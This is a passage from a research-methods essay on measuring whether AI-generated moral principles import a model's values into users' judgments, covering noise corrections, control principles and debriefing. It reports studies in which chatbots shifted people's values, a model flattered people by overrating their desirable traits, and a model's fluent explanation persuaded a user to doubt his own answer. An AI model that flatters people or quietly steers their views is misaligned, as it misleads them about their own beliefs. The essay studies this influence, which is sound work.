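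A model's ratings may not reveal all its leanings. It could rate the manager's lie much as most people do and still appeal to autonomy whenever it writes a principle. Prior-only principles, which a model writes without any real person's verdicts, can reveal this habit.

### Calculating model pull

Let $x_i$ be a person's first rating of case $i$, $y_i$ the later rating, and $m_i$ the model's average. Model pull is

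$$P = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)(m_i - x_i)}{\sum_i (m_i - x_i)^2}.$$

The first bracket is the person's change and the second is the original distance to the model. With three cases, the calculation might look like this:

| First rating | Model | Later rating | Change | Distance | Change × distance | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 300 | 900 |
| 60 | 70 | 65 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
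| 80 | 40 | 70 | −10 | −40 | 400 | 1,600 |

The products sum to 750 and the squares to 2,600, so the pull is $750/2600$, or about 0.29. This person has moved a little under a third of the way to the model's ratings. A pull of 0 means no net movement toward the model, 1 means the person has adopted its ratings, and a negative number means the person has moved away.

Psychologists who study advice use a similar measure called weight of advice, which divides the change in a single judgment by that judgment's initial distance from the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains why it isn't enough to check how close people end up to the advice. Someone whose final answer is near the model's may have moved a long way or may have started near it.

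In the table, the three weights of advice are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.25, with an average of 0.36. The pull is lower because it gives more weight to cases where the person started far from the model. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes in an appendix that fitting one weight to all the judgments by least squares is the same as averaging the separate ratios, with each weighted by the squared distance between the person's first rating and the model's. This keeps cases where the person started close to the model from distorting the result. If the model's rating is 61 and someone goes from 60 to 65, the ratio is 5, which would swamp an ordinary average but hardly affect the pull.

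The usual alternative is to drop small distances and cap extreme ratios. In a supplementary analysis, the same study kept only rounds with a gap of at least five units and limited every ratio to between 0 and 1. That limit would be risky for moral ratings because it counts every movement away from the model as zero while still counting movements toward it as positive, so people whose ratings changed at random would seem to be following the model.

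For a group, researchers can add up the products and squares over all participants before dividing. One person's 40 ratings aren't independent, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole participants, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* did 20,000 times. Researchers also need cases on which people and the model disagree, which they can find in a pilot study with other people. Picking cases from each participant's own first ratings would select for ratings that were extreme by chance.

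### How noise imitates influence

Suppose Ana's settled view of a case is 50 and the model's rating is 30. Her first answer is off by ten points and is equally likely to be 60 or 40. Her second answer happens to be 50, and she gets no feedback from the model.

If she first said 60, she seems to have moved 10 points toward a model that was 30 points away, which adds 300 to the numerator. If she first said 40, she seems to have moved 10 points away from a model that was 10 points away, which subtracts only 100. Because these errors don't cancel, the pull over many such cases is $(300 - 100)/(900 + 100) = 0.20$, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

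The error in the first rating appears in both the change and the distance, and it pushes them the same way. In general, if the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the typical distance between people's settled views and the model's ratings is $L$ (the root mean square, to be exact), the spurious pull is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If ratings have a standard deviation of 22 and a test-retest reliability of 0.7, $\sigma$ is about 12. With $L$ at 20, the spurious pull is then about 0.26, nearly as large as the 0.29 in the worked example. The bias is largest for people who already agree with the model, because almost all of their measured distance is error.

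Statisticians have long known about this problem, which they call mathematical coupling. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* explains it for brain-stimulation studies, where researchers correlate people's starting performance with their improvement. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* recounts that in many trials, blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with the highest initial pressure, but that this pattern disappeared under more suitable analyses.

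Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, found apparent conformity to opinions that participants had never seen. Thirteen students rated 280 faces for attractiveness. After each rating, the researchers told them that the average rating of 200 other students was on the screen but that they wouldn't be able to see it. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again, and their ratings had moved toward the invisible averages, which a computer had made up. The relationship was statistically significant (a coefficient of 0.082, $p < 0.001$), but the coefficient fell to 0.005 when Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating.

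The same adjustment would probably not be enough for a feedback loop. The computer created each invisible average by shifting the student's own rating up or down by a few points, so the average added no information about the face, whereas a model's rating of a moral case does add information about the case. If the model and most people rate a case near 30 and Ana starts at 60, regression to the mean will probably lower her next answer. The model's rating helps to predict that drop even if she never learns anything about the model.

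### Two baselines and an arm with no model

A better remedy is to have participants rate the cases twice before they see any principles. Researchers use one set of ratings, $x_i$, to calculate the distance and the other, $x'_i$, to calculate the change. An accidental 60 in the first set still exaggerates the distance, but it no longer creates a change in the same direction. The bottom of the formula needs one distance from each set too, or error would inflate it and make real pull look too small:

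$$P^* = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - x'_i)(m_i - x_i)}{\sum_i (m_i - x'_i)(m_i - x_i)}$$

Suppose the person in the table had rated the three cases a second time before the loop, giving 26, 58 and 74. The changes from this second baseline are 4, 7 and −4, and the formula gives $350/2200$, or about 0.16. Researchers can also swap the two baselines and average the two results. Here the swap gives 0.29, and the average is 0.225. The gap between 0.16 and 0.29 shows how unreliable an estimate from only three cases can be.

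Economists use the same technique. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, replicated three classic experiments with students at Caltech and found that correcting for measurement error changed the results substantially. Different ways of measuring people's attitudes to risk had seemed barely to agree, but after the correction they agreed closely. Their remedy, which Healy explains to students in *Instrumental Variable (IV) to deal with Measurement Error (ME)*, combines asking for the same thing twice with instrumental variables, a method in which one noisy measurement stands in for the reliable part of another. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026), which concerns how people respond to their peers' behaviour, splits each group at random and uses one half's average to correct for the error in the other's.

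The method depends on the errors in the two baseline ratings being unrelated. If participants rate the cases twice in ten minutes, they'll remember many of their first answers and repeat them, including any random errors. Leaving a few days between the baselines would help, though some participants would drop out.

Correcting for noise, even perfectly, does not remove real changes of mind that have nothing to do with the model. People who reconsider a judgment may drift toward more common opinions, which the model may share. Researchers should therefore compute the same pull, using the same model ratings, in an arm that saw no model output. If the pull is 0.20 in the feedback loop and 0.12 in the other arm, only 0.08 is due to the loop.

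In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons, 2015), 54 women rated 180 faces twice, and only half of them saw supposed group ratings after their first answers. The other half also moved toward the group ratings, which the computer had drawn but never displayed to them. In that control group, the second rating fell by about 0.37 points for every point by which the first exceeded the person's own average. Schnuerch and colleagues subtracted this expected fall from the changes in the group that had seen the ratings. The average conformity score, which is based on the correlation between the group's deviation and the person's change, dropped from 0.235 to 0.100. More than half of the apparent influence was an artefact, but the remainder was clearly above zero.

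### Assigning people to models that disagree

Even after these corrections, a study with only one extracting model can't distinguish importing the model's views from aiding reflection very well, because Ana might have reached the model's opinion by herself. A stronger test randomly assigns participants to extracting models with different leanings. Each person still gets principles induced from their own ratings, so if groups that began with similar views end with different ones, the difference must come from the models.

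Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two models' ratings of case $i$, and let $\bar{y}_{A,i}$ and $\bar{y}_{B,i}$ be the average final ratings in the two arms. Researchers can measure how far the arms have separated, as a share of the gap between the models:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i (\bar{y}_{A,i} - \bar{y}_{B,i})(a_i - b_i)}{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

If model A rates a case 30 points above model B and people in arm A finish 6 points above people in arm B, that case contributes a share of 0.2. If each model moves its participants a fifth of the way toward its own ratings, $C$ is 0.2 overall. The first ratings don't appear in the formula, so errors in them can't create a spurious result. Adjusting for the first ratings can still make the estimate more precise.

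This works only if the models disagree, and commercial models often don't. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), language models judged everyday moral conflicts from posts written by one of the people involved. Every model except Qwen3-235B-A22B leaned more toward blaming the writer than human judges did. If two models share a leaning, they could import it equally, and $C$ would be zero.

Researchers can instead instruct the models to lean in opposite directions, but the instructions may not work as intended. In the same study, assigned personas changed the models' verdicts, and political personas changed them most, but the average verdict stayed on the blaming side of the scale under every persona. Researchers therefore need to record the instructed models' ratings too, and check that $a_i$ and $b_i$ are far apart.

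*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* shows how large the separation can be when researchers make the leanings explicit. The chatbots that stressed duties (rule-based) and consequences (outcome-based) both ran on GPT-4o. The researchers measured people's inclinations with ten dilemmas in which a harmful act brings the better overall result and ten in which it doesn't. If someone rejects the act in a share $h$ of the first ten and a share $k$ of the second, the standard calculation is

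$$U = k - h, \qquad R = \frac{h}{1 - U},$$

where $U$ is the outcome-based inclination and $R$ the rule-based one. A person who rejects 5 of the first ten acts and 9 of the second ten has $U = 0.4$ and $R \approx 0.83$.

Before the conversations in the first experiment, the two arms differed by only $d = 0.02$ on the rule-based inclination and 0.09 on the outcome-based one. Afterward, they differed by 0.90 and 0.98, each in the direction of the chatbot's programming. Extra thinking time or talking with an AI in general can't explain these gaps, because both arms had those. However, 34 of the 160 recruits didn't finish all three sessions, and if different sorts of people dropped out of the two arms after assignment, that could account for a little of the gap.

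The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control arm whose participants judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this arm, the rule-based chatbot raised the rule-based inclination by $d = 0.77$, and the outcome-based chatbot raised the outcome-based inclination by 0.67. The rule-based chatbot also lowered the outcome-based inclination by 0.75, while the outcome-based chatbot barely changed the rule-based inclination. Comparing only the two chatbot arms would not have shown this asymmetry. The experiment took no measurements beforehand, so it relies entirely on random assignment to make the arms comparable.

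The effects may also have spread beyond the dilemmas. Participants then judged 11 proposed public policies they had not discussed with the chatbot. In the rule-based arm, the increase in rule-based inclination was statistically linked to lower agreement with ten of them. Researchers who run a feedback loop should therefore also calculate pull and $C$ on held-out cases, where participants can't repeat what they read about a particular case.

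A typical extracting model would probably have a smaller effect. Each of these chatbots argued from one moral theory about every dilemma, whereas an extracting model is supposed to start from the person's own ratings. Participants also gave their verdict on each dilemma right after discussing it. The experiment shows that opposed models can reveal import, but not how much import occurs when nobody has told the model what to promote.

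### A model told to name no values

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, come closer to that ordinary situation. They assigned 200 American adults, 50 to each arm, to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text. They told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to advocate values or recommend a decision, and the prompt named no values. They registered their plans before collecting data.

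Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether a man should take a better-paid job in another city when his partner likes the one they live in. The AI appeared only for the second dilemma. After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled 19 short portraits of people with different values. The main score, personal focus, measured how much they prioritized values such as achievement and independence over values such as tradition and concern for others.

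On ratings from 1 to 6, people who talked with a chatbot shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points further toward personal focus than those who read the text. The effect sizes were 0.37 for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT. The differences from the control arm had largely disappeared by the next dilemma. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and people didn't report caring much less about others. Their opinions of the chatbot did not reliably predict how far they moved, so asking participants whether they trusted the model would not have identified those it affected.

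The three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction and by similar amounts. The largest difference between any two was 0.145 points, and the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.372 or more. If Rahman and colleagues had compared the chatbots only with one another, they would have found no effect. An experiment on the feedback loop therefore needs an arm with no model output as well as models that disagree.

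It is less clear whether the chatbots imported their own values. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier audits in which commercial models expressed values typical of Western, educated and wealthy populations, and personal focus fits that pattern. But they did not compare participants' answers with the chatbots' answers to the same portraits, so they can't calculate a pull toward the chatbots' views. The conversations also took about 3.7 minutes longer than reading the text, and the extra time spent thinking about a job offer could by itself have made participants' ambitions more prominent.

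### Convergence and borrowed wording

Researchers sometimes test for imported views by checking whether people's opinions become more alike, as they should if a model draws everyone toward one set of opinions. If everyone moves a fraction $p$ of the way to the model's position, the differences between them shrink by that fraction and the variance falls to $(1-p)^2$ of its original value. For example, $p = 0.2$ would leave 64% of the variance.

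If a model raises everyone's rating by eight points, the differences between people stay the same. The conversations in Rahman and colleagues' study may have had this kind of effect, since people shifted together toward personal focus but the study detected no convergence in which values they ranked highest. People did later become more similar in how sharply they distinguished between values. The tests for convergence were also weak. The study could reliably detect only a change of about 23 degrees or more in how widely people's profiles were spread around a circle of values.

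Spread is hard to measure. With 50 people per arm, the ratio of two standard deviations has a standard error of about 14%, so a pull of 0.2, which reduces the standard deviation by 20%, would usually go undetected. Variance can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model, such as when people get tired and choose ratings nearer the middle.

A person's wording may also show that they have moved toward the model. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the chatbot's messages to that person. Any two texts about the same job offer share some words, so they also compared the advice with a yoked conversation, in which the same chatbot discussed the same dilemma with someone else. Advice shared more content words with the person's own conversation than with the yoked one, by 5 to 7 percentage points, and was closer to it in meaning ($d_z$ from 0.56 to 0.91). People rarely copied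 whole phrases, and the longest shared run averaged about one and a half content words.

This comparison is good at finding what was particular to one conversation, but it cancels out any leaning the chatbot showed in every conversation. That is a serious limitation here, because each chatbot's replies to different people were very similar (averaging about 0.89, where 1 means the same direction of meaning), while the participants' messages varied much more (0.49 to 0.56). To find a shared leaning, researchers would also have to compare people's words with those of an opposed model, or with what people write without having seen any model.

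Shared words can also come from the participant. If someone types "loyalty", the chatbot repeats it and the person then uses it in their advice, the texts overlap without any influence from the chatbot. Ana might borrow the model's phrase about decisions because it puts into words what she has always thought. Someone else could adopt the model's view completely and explain it in their own words. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the amount of borrowing didn't explain how far people's values shifted.

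### When the model has the better reasons

Pull measures the direction and size of a person's movement, and by itself it doesn't show a fault in the person or the model. Moving toward a model can be good. If the model's principle leads Ana to consider the employees who might have looked for other work, she has learned something relevant, and she would be right to change her rating if a friend had made the same point.

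An imported opinion can be better than the one it replaced, but its source still matters because the feedback loop presents its principles as an account of what the person already thinks. If those principles are actually the model's, the feedback misinforms someone who wants to know their own views, though someone who wants moral advice may not object.

Comparing two models that give conflicting verdicts on a case helps a little in judging whether participants moved for good reasons. If each model shifts its own participants equally far toward its verdict, the two groups can't both be moving toward the right one, though each model might still have raised a consideration that its participants had overlooked. If one model shifts its participants much further, it may have better arguments, but it may also write more persuasively or express more familiar ideas.

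People can also be moved by bad reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had people in Russia judge moral dilemmas after hearing answers that the researchers had written to contradict common moral opinion. When a supposed AI gave only its answers, they had relatively little influence. When it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification, people conformed about as much as they did to a unanimous group of six humans. The paper describes its conformity index confusingly, so the exact sizes of these effects are hard to interpret, but adding reasons made the same answers more influential, even though the researchers had chosen those answers before anyone asked whether the reasons were sound.

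## Choosing control principles: another person's, random, generic or reversed

Participants might endorse 78% of the principles that a model has induced from their ratings. To judge whether the model has captured their views, researchers need to know what percentage they would endorse if the principles had been produced without their ratings. Researchers can find out by showing some participants control principles, which resemble the real ones but come from another source. The source matters because a weak control can make almost any feedback look insightful.

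### Why acceptance proves little

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer described a trick he had played on 39 of his students. They filled in a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, and a week later he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements in them came from a newsstand astrology book. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the sketch 4.26 on average for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. They marked an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements (78%) as true of themselves.

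Some statements were much easier to accept than others. All but one student agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 18 agreed that their sexual adjustment had presented problems. A researcher therefore learns almost nothing about a student from their agreement with the statement about self-criticism. Forer concluded that people are easier to mislead when they judge a whole sketch than single statements. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire behind it 4. Asking participants about each principle separately is better than asking whether the model understood them.

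People are also willing to believe made-up predictions about themselves that are attributed to AI. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play a simulated investment game and then read predictions about their future investing. The researchers had made up all the predictions, which they attributed to AI, astrology and personality psychology. Participants generally found them convincing. In the analysis's reference group, favourable predictions had an estimated validity rating of 5.10 out of 7 when attributed to AI, and 0.66 points lower when attributed to astrology. The study found no evidence that analytical thinkers were harder to convince. Improvements in AI since 2024 don't weaken the result, because no AI had analysed anyone's behaviour, but people's attitudes to AI may have changed.

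A person can accept feedback that contradicts their own answer. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model, answering for him, gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading the model's explanation, he called it "really true" and said that he just didn't think about it. The model had wrongly scored his silence as indifference, and its fluent explanation seems to have persuaded him to doubt his own answer.

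Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, produced this kind of acceptance on purpose. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. The experimenters then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read out three of the answers and explain them. By then a hidden slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, so two of the statements were now the opposite of what the person had rated. The ratings were unchanged, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it strongly.

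69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued coherently for the position they had rejected minutes earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* recounts the original 2005 experiment, in which people explained why they had preferred a face that they had turned down.

Participants in the moral survey corrected about 47% of the reversed answers, counting those who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. They were more likely to correct an answer they had felt strongly about, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than others. Participants accepted the reversed statements at least partly because they believed they had already agreed to them. A feedback loop gives people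 much the same reason to accept its principles when it presents them as an account of their own judgments.

### Yoked principles

The most useful control is usually a set of principles that the model induced from another person's judgments. Suppose 200 participants see their own principles, and each of those 200 sets also goes to one randomly chosen participant in a second arm. Both arms read the same principles, so on average they see the same length, tone, plausibility and flattery, and the same leaning that the model may put into everything it writes. The arms differ only in whether participants read their own principles or someone else's.

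If both arms become equally coherent, matching the principles to the participant contributed nothing, and the gain must have come from something the arms share, such as extra time or reading any sensible principles. If participants who see their own principles gain more, the difference depends on the model having read their judgments.

This comparison excludes any success the feedback loop has in finding views that most people share. Ana may have thought hard about why cruelty is wrong, but a principle about cruelty induced from a stranger's ratings will probably fit her just as well. When researchers subtract the yoked result, they remove her agreement with that principle and keep only the part of the effect that depends on how she differs from other people. That part may be much smaller than the part of her morality that she holds sincerely.

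A control that uses yoked principles can also fail to remove all of the import. Ana accepts her principle about decisions because it fits her rating of the doctor, and she then changes her mind about the manager because of it. A stranger whose ratings it doesn't fit may reject it and change nothing. If the model favours autonomy, it has moved Ana further than the stranger because the principle that reflected its leaning also fit her ratings. Researchers who subtract the yoked arm's gain in coherence would count this as reflective aid, so they should also compare model pull between the two arms. If people who see their own principles gain more coherence and also move further toward the model's ratings, the extra coherence may be partly imported.

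### Prior-only principles

To find out what the model would write without a participant's ratings, researchers can give it just the 20 cases and ask for five principles that would account for a thoughtful person's verdicts. The rest of the prompt should stay the same. Participants who see these principles go through the same steps as everyone else, but the principles contain nothing about them or any other participant. If they move as far toward the model's ratings as participants who saw principles based on their own ratings, the model can produce that effect without using their judgments.

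Alternatively, researchers can keep the participant's ratings but shuffle them among the cases. The prompt then looks the same as in the real loop, and the participant's ratings are just as harsh or lenient overall. But shuffled ratings can force the model to explain nonsense. If shuffling gives Ana's four lies a 15 for the grandmother, 60 for the novel, 85 for the doctor and 75 for the manager, the model might write, "People in authority may lie to those in their care, but relatives owe each other the truth." Hardly anyone would accept that, so the comparison would make the real principles look better than they are. Principles from the cases alone will usually be more sensible, but writing them is a different task, because the model has no verdicts to explain. I'd expect—

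without direct evidence—that participants would endorse these more often than the shuffled kind, so an experiment with room for both should include both.

Before recruiting anyone for the main study, researchers can check how much participants' ratings affect the principles the model writes. They run the model on the ratings of, say, 50 pilot participants, and once more on the cases alone. Judges who don't know which principles came from ratings then decide how many of those principles mean the same as one written from the cases alone. If 45 of the 50 participants get the same principle about autonomy, their ratings have little influence on what the model writes.

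### Principles from a pool and generic principles

Researchers can also pool all the induced principles and draw five at random for each participant. A yoked set comes from one person's judgments, so its principles tend to fit together, whereas random ones may repeat or contradict each other. If yoked principles raise coherence more than random ones do, part of the gain comes from reading a consistent set of views, even if the views are someone else's.

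A pool also makes it possible to measure how popular each principle is. If 30 strangers see a principle and 27 endorse it, its owner's endorsement is weak evidence that the model understood the owner. If only 9 of the 30 endorse it, the owner's agreement means much more. Let $e_j$ be 1 if the owner endorses principle $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ be the share of strangers who endorse it. The average of

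$$e_j - s_j$$

over all principles shows how much more readily people accept their own. A principle that everyone accepts adds nothing to this average.

To make a set of generic principles, researchers write broad statements, test them on people outside the study, and keep those that at least 90% accept. Everyone in this arm sees the same five principles. Participants will probably endorse these more often than their own, so there is no point in subtracting one endorsement rate from the other. The arm is still useful for other outcomes, such as how consistently people treat equivalent cases. If people who read generic principles become as consistent as people who read their own, the specific content of the induced principles made no difference.

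### Reversed principles

A reversed principle keeps the subject and much of the wording of a participant's own principle but reverses its judgment. Ana's principle might become "A lie is wrong even if it spares someone pain and leaves their decisions to them." People who accept anything labelled as theirs will endorse both versions. Economists have similarly used control axioms to check whether people accept every rule they are shown.

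Reversing a principle can also separate the effect of its direction from the effect of drawing attention to its subject. Both versions make Ana think about decisions. If she lowers her rating of the manager after reading either one, the reminder alone may have been enough to change her rating.

But a reversed principle is often an easy control to beat, as the persona test in the study by Yun and colleagues illustrates. Each of the 20 participants answered two general questions and three that they had written themselves, such as what they would ask a possible friend. A model then answered the same questions in four different ways. It used the participant's chats, the participant's scores on a values questionnaire, a random set of scores, or an instruction to express the opposite of the participant's views. Participants rated the unlabelled answers from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much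 like me). The averages were:

| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Participant's questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

On personal questions, the answers based on chats scored 2.56 points higher than the opposed ones but only 1.13 points higher than the random ones. Some participants gave random answers middling scores because those answers were pleasant or general enough to suit almost anybody.

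Comparison with an obvious opposite tests only whether the model got the broad direction of someone's views right. Answers written for a generic friendly person in their twenties who valued fun and fairness would probably have beaten the opposite too. To test whether the answers were specific to the participant, Yun and colleagues would have needed to compare them with answers based on another participant's chats.

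The opposed answers were also easy to spot, and some participants remarked aloud on how wrong they were. Style may have helped participants spot them, since the ratings combined content and style. In one published example, the opposed answer contains "I would posit", while the other three use "gotta".

Opposites aren't always incompatible, either. One participant gave the top score to both the matching and the opposed answer to a question, explaining that they didn't contradict each other. Moral principles raise the same difficulty. The opposite of Ana's principle could be that such lies are always wrong, that they are sometimes wrong, or that a lie is permissible only if it does take away a decision. Researchers need to choose one kind of reversal in advance and use it throughout.

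### What remains after subtraction

The following figures are invented. Suppose people endorse 78% of their own principles, 70% of yoked principles and 66% of prior-only principles. The differences are

$$78 - 70 = 8 \quad \text{and} \quad 78 - 66 = 12.$$

So only 8 to 12 of the 78 points come from the person's own judgments. The lower figure includes only what distinguishes the person from other participants. The higher figure adds the 4 points that the model gained from seeing any participant's ratings, presumably because those ratings contained information about common opinion that it didn't already have.

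The other 66 points may reflect sincere agreement rather than gullibility. People can agree with a principle that the model wrote without any information about them, so their agreement can't show that the model understood them.

It also helps to compare each gain with the largest gain possible. If people accept 70% of a stranger's principles, the acceptance rate for their own can be at most 30 points higher, so a gain of 8 points is 27% of the maximum. A gain of 12 points over the prior-only rate is 35% of the maximum for that comparison. These percentages make the model look better than the raw differences do, and researchers should report both.

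These differences are small enough that sampling error matters. With 200 people per arm and a standard deviation of 25 points in the share of principles each person endorses, the standard error of a difference between two arms is 2.5 points. The 95% interval would run from about 3 to 13 for the 8-point difference and from about 7 to 17 for the 12-point one. For the 4-point difference between yoked and prior-only principles, it would run from about −1 to 9, so that difference might be due to chance.

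Researchers who care only about endorsement can get more precise estimates by showing each participant a shuffled list of some of their own principles and some controls. This removes the effect of stable differences in how readily people agree. The design doesn't work for coherence or model pull, because each participant reads both kinds of principle before giving a single set of later ratings, so researchers can't tell which kind changed them.

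### Picking one's own set out of three

Participants can also try to pick out their own principles from three unlabelled sets, one induced from their own ratings and two from other people's. Forer noted in 1949 that similar matching procedures had supported some inferences that trained clinicians drew from personality tests, but not the claims of people who used unstandardised handwriting analysis.

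Someone who guesses has a one in three chance of being right. Among 60 participants, the probability of at least $k$ correct picks by guessing is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{x=k}^{60} \binom{60}{x} \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^x \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{60-x}.$$

Guessing produces 20 correct picks on average. It produces 26 or more 6.8% of the time, 27 or more 4.0%, and 30 or more 0.6%. So 27 is the lowest count that passes the usual 5% threshold.

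A sample can pass this test even if fewer than one in five participants recognised their own set. If a share $q$ of participants truly recognise their set and the rest guess, the expected share of correct picks is $q + (1-q)/3$. With 27 correct picks out of 60, or 45%, $q$ is about 0.18. The test is also fairly weak with 60 people. If half of all participants would pick correctly, a sample of that size would reach the threshold only about 82% of the time.

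People might choose the most flattering or best-written set of principles. Researchers can guard against this by dividing the 60 participants into 20 groups of three and showing everyone in a group the same three sets, one induced from each member's ratings. If all three choose the most attractive set, exactly one of them has chosen their own, so attractiveness can't raise the expected number of correct choices above 20. Everyone must also have rated the same cases, or a participant could identify their set from its subject matter.

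A separate version of the test could replace one of the two decoys with a prior-only set, which reflects the model's default morality. If participants often chose that set, they would be mistaking the model's morality for their own. However, the one-in-three benchmark would no longer be reliable, because a prior-only set belongs to nobody and might be more or less attractive than the others.

Participants should take the matching test before they see any feedback, since a set they have already endorsed will look familiar. But reading three sets of principles could change their later ratings, so it is safer to run the test with separate participants. A good result would show that the principles contain something recognisable about individuals, but not that the feedback loop helps them.

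### Keeping the controls comparable

Even well-chosen controls can differ from the real principles in ways unrelated to the person, such as tone. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, people rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points less valid than favourable ones on the seven-point scale. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, reports that people also found favourable predictions more personal, reliable and useful, though this appears to be an analysis of the same 238 participants. If a model writes "You care deeply about other people's freedom" from someone's ratings and "Lying is sometimes acceptable" from the cases alone, the person could endorse the first more strongly simply because it is a compliment.

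Models may flatter people without being told to. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, used a model to infer the communication styles of 20 employees from their workplace messages and meetings. The model consistently overrated socially desirable traits. Participants then compared unlabelled replies to workplace situations, and generally preferred replies based on the inferred profile to generic ones and to ones based on their self-ratings. However, only the profile-based replies drew on excerpts from the participant's real behaviour, so participants may have preferred them because the profile was accurate or because concrete detail is appealing.

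Yoked sets avoid most of these problems if both arms read the same principles. Researchers have to match the other controls deliberately. People outside the study can rate every principle for plausibility, clarity and how flattering it is, without knowing where it came from. For each participant's own set, researchers then choose a control set with similar ratings and word count. They should fix the matching rules before they see any results, because someone who keeps rewriting the controls can make the difference larger or smaller at will.

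Matching on plausibility also helps identify absurd controls. If people endorse 78% of their own principles and 20% of reversed ones, the 58-point gap may show only that the reversed principles are ridiculous. In the same experiment, the gap might be 8 points with a yoked control, which uses another person's principles.

Yoked principles have the opposite problem of sometimes fitting the recipient very well. Researchers should record how accurately each set of principles predicts its recipient's original held-out ratings, corrected for the base rate. Suppose the corrected fit averages 0.33 for people's own principles and 0.30 for yoked ones. The two arms then received almost the same treatment, so similar results in both would be little evidence about whether personal feedback works. If the yoked fit is 0.10, similar results are much stronger evidence against the claim that the model helped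 people by understanding them.

Keeping the random pairing is better than giving each participant principles from whoever disagreed with them most. Under that alternative, people with unusual views would supply far more than their share of the yoked sets, so participants in different arms would no longer read the same principles. Some apparent disagreement would also be random error in the first ratings. With random pairing, the analysis can examine whether people respond more strongly to sets that fit them better. That comparison isn't fully randomised, since people with common views receive well-fitting sets more often, but it can show whether accidental matches have hidden an effect.

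### Deception and debriefing

Researchers who tell participants in a yoked arm that a model wrote the principles from their answers are lying to those participants about their own moral views. The lie may be necessary to reproduce the feedback loop users would experience. Often a vaguer statement will do, such as "A language model wrote these principles about the cases you have just rated." This is true in every arm, so researchers can use the same wording throughout. It still lets participants wrongly conclude that the principles came from their own answers, and it may weaken the effect that a personal label has in a real product. Source labels can also have their own effects, which researchers need to test separately.

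Participants can consent at the start to researchers withholding some details until the end. Hall and colleagues obtained written consent and ethics board approval, and afterwards showed participants how the hidden slip had reversed their answers. They began the debriefing with general questions about the survey, then asked whether anything had seemed odd, and only then revealed the trick. This order lets researchers find out who was suspicious without prompting the suspicion themselves. They shouldn't drop suspicious participants from the main analysis, because people are more likely to become suspicious when the principles don't fit, and the yoked arm would be left with mostly those whom the principles happened to suit.

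The debriefing has to tell each participant which principles came from their own ratings. It should also explain that accepting a stranger's principles is common, because people can find the discovery embarrassing, as many of Forer's students did. When Forer asked 32 of the students three weeks later how they had rated the sketch, eight recalled a lower rating than they had given and none recalled a higher one. Researchers should therefore collect every rating they need before the debriefing.

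Debriefing has to wait until after any delayed retest, so participants may spend weeks with a false idea of what they believe. Researchers can limit the harm by leaving out cases close to decisions participants are likely to face, such as whether to end a relative's medical treatment. Reversed principles need the most care, since participants may have defended a view they reject. Participants should be able to see their original answers, read the principles the model actually induced from those answers, and withdraw their data if they object to the deception.

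## Letting people resolve conflicts between principles and judgments

Ana endorsed a principle that implies the manager's lie was wrong, although she had rated the lie 60. She lowered the rating, but she could have kept it and rewritten the principle. How often people give up the rating rather than the principle can help researchers tell whether the feedback aids reflection or imports the model's views, as long as the screen doesn't steer people toward either choice.

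### What the screen should offer

The screen should first ask whether the participant sees a conflict at all. Ana might think that the staff had no decision to make before Christmas, in which case her principle and her rating already agree. If she does see a conflict, she needs four options:

- Change the verdict. She lowers her rating from 60 to 25.
- Change the principle. She replaces the part about decisions with one about health.
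- Add an exception. She keeps the principle and the 60, but exempts lies that last only a week or two.
- Leave the conflict. She keeps both as they are.

She should also be able to combine these options. None should be preselected, and all should take about the same effort. If changing a rating takes one click and changing a principle means composing a sentence, tired participants will change their ratings. Asking for a one-line explanation for every option makes the effort more equal.

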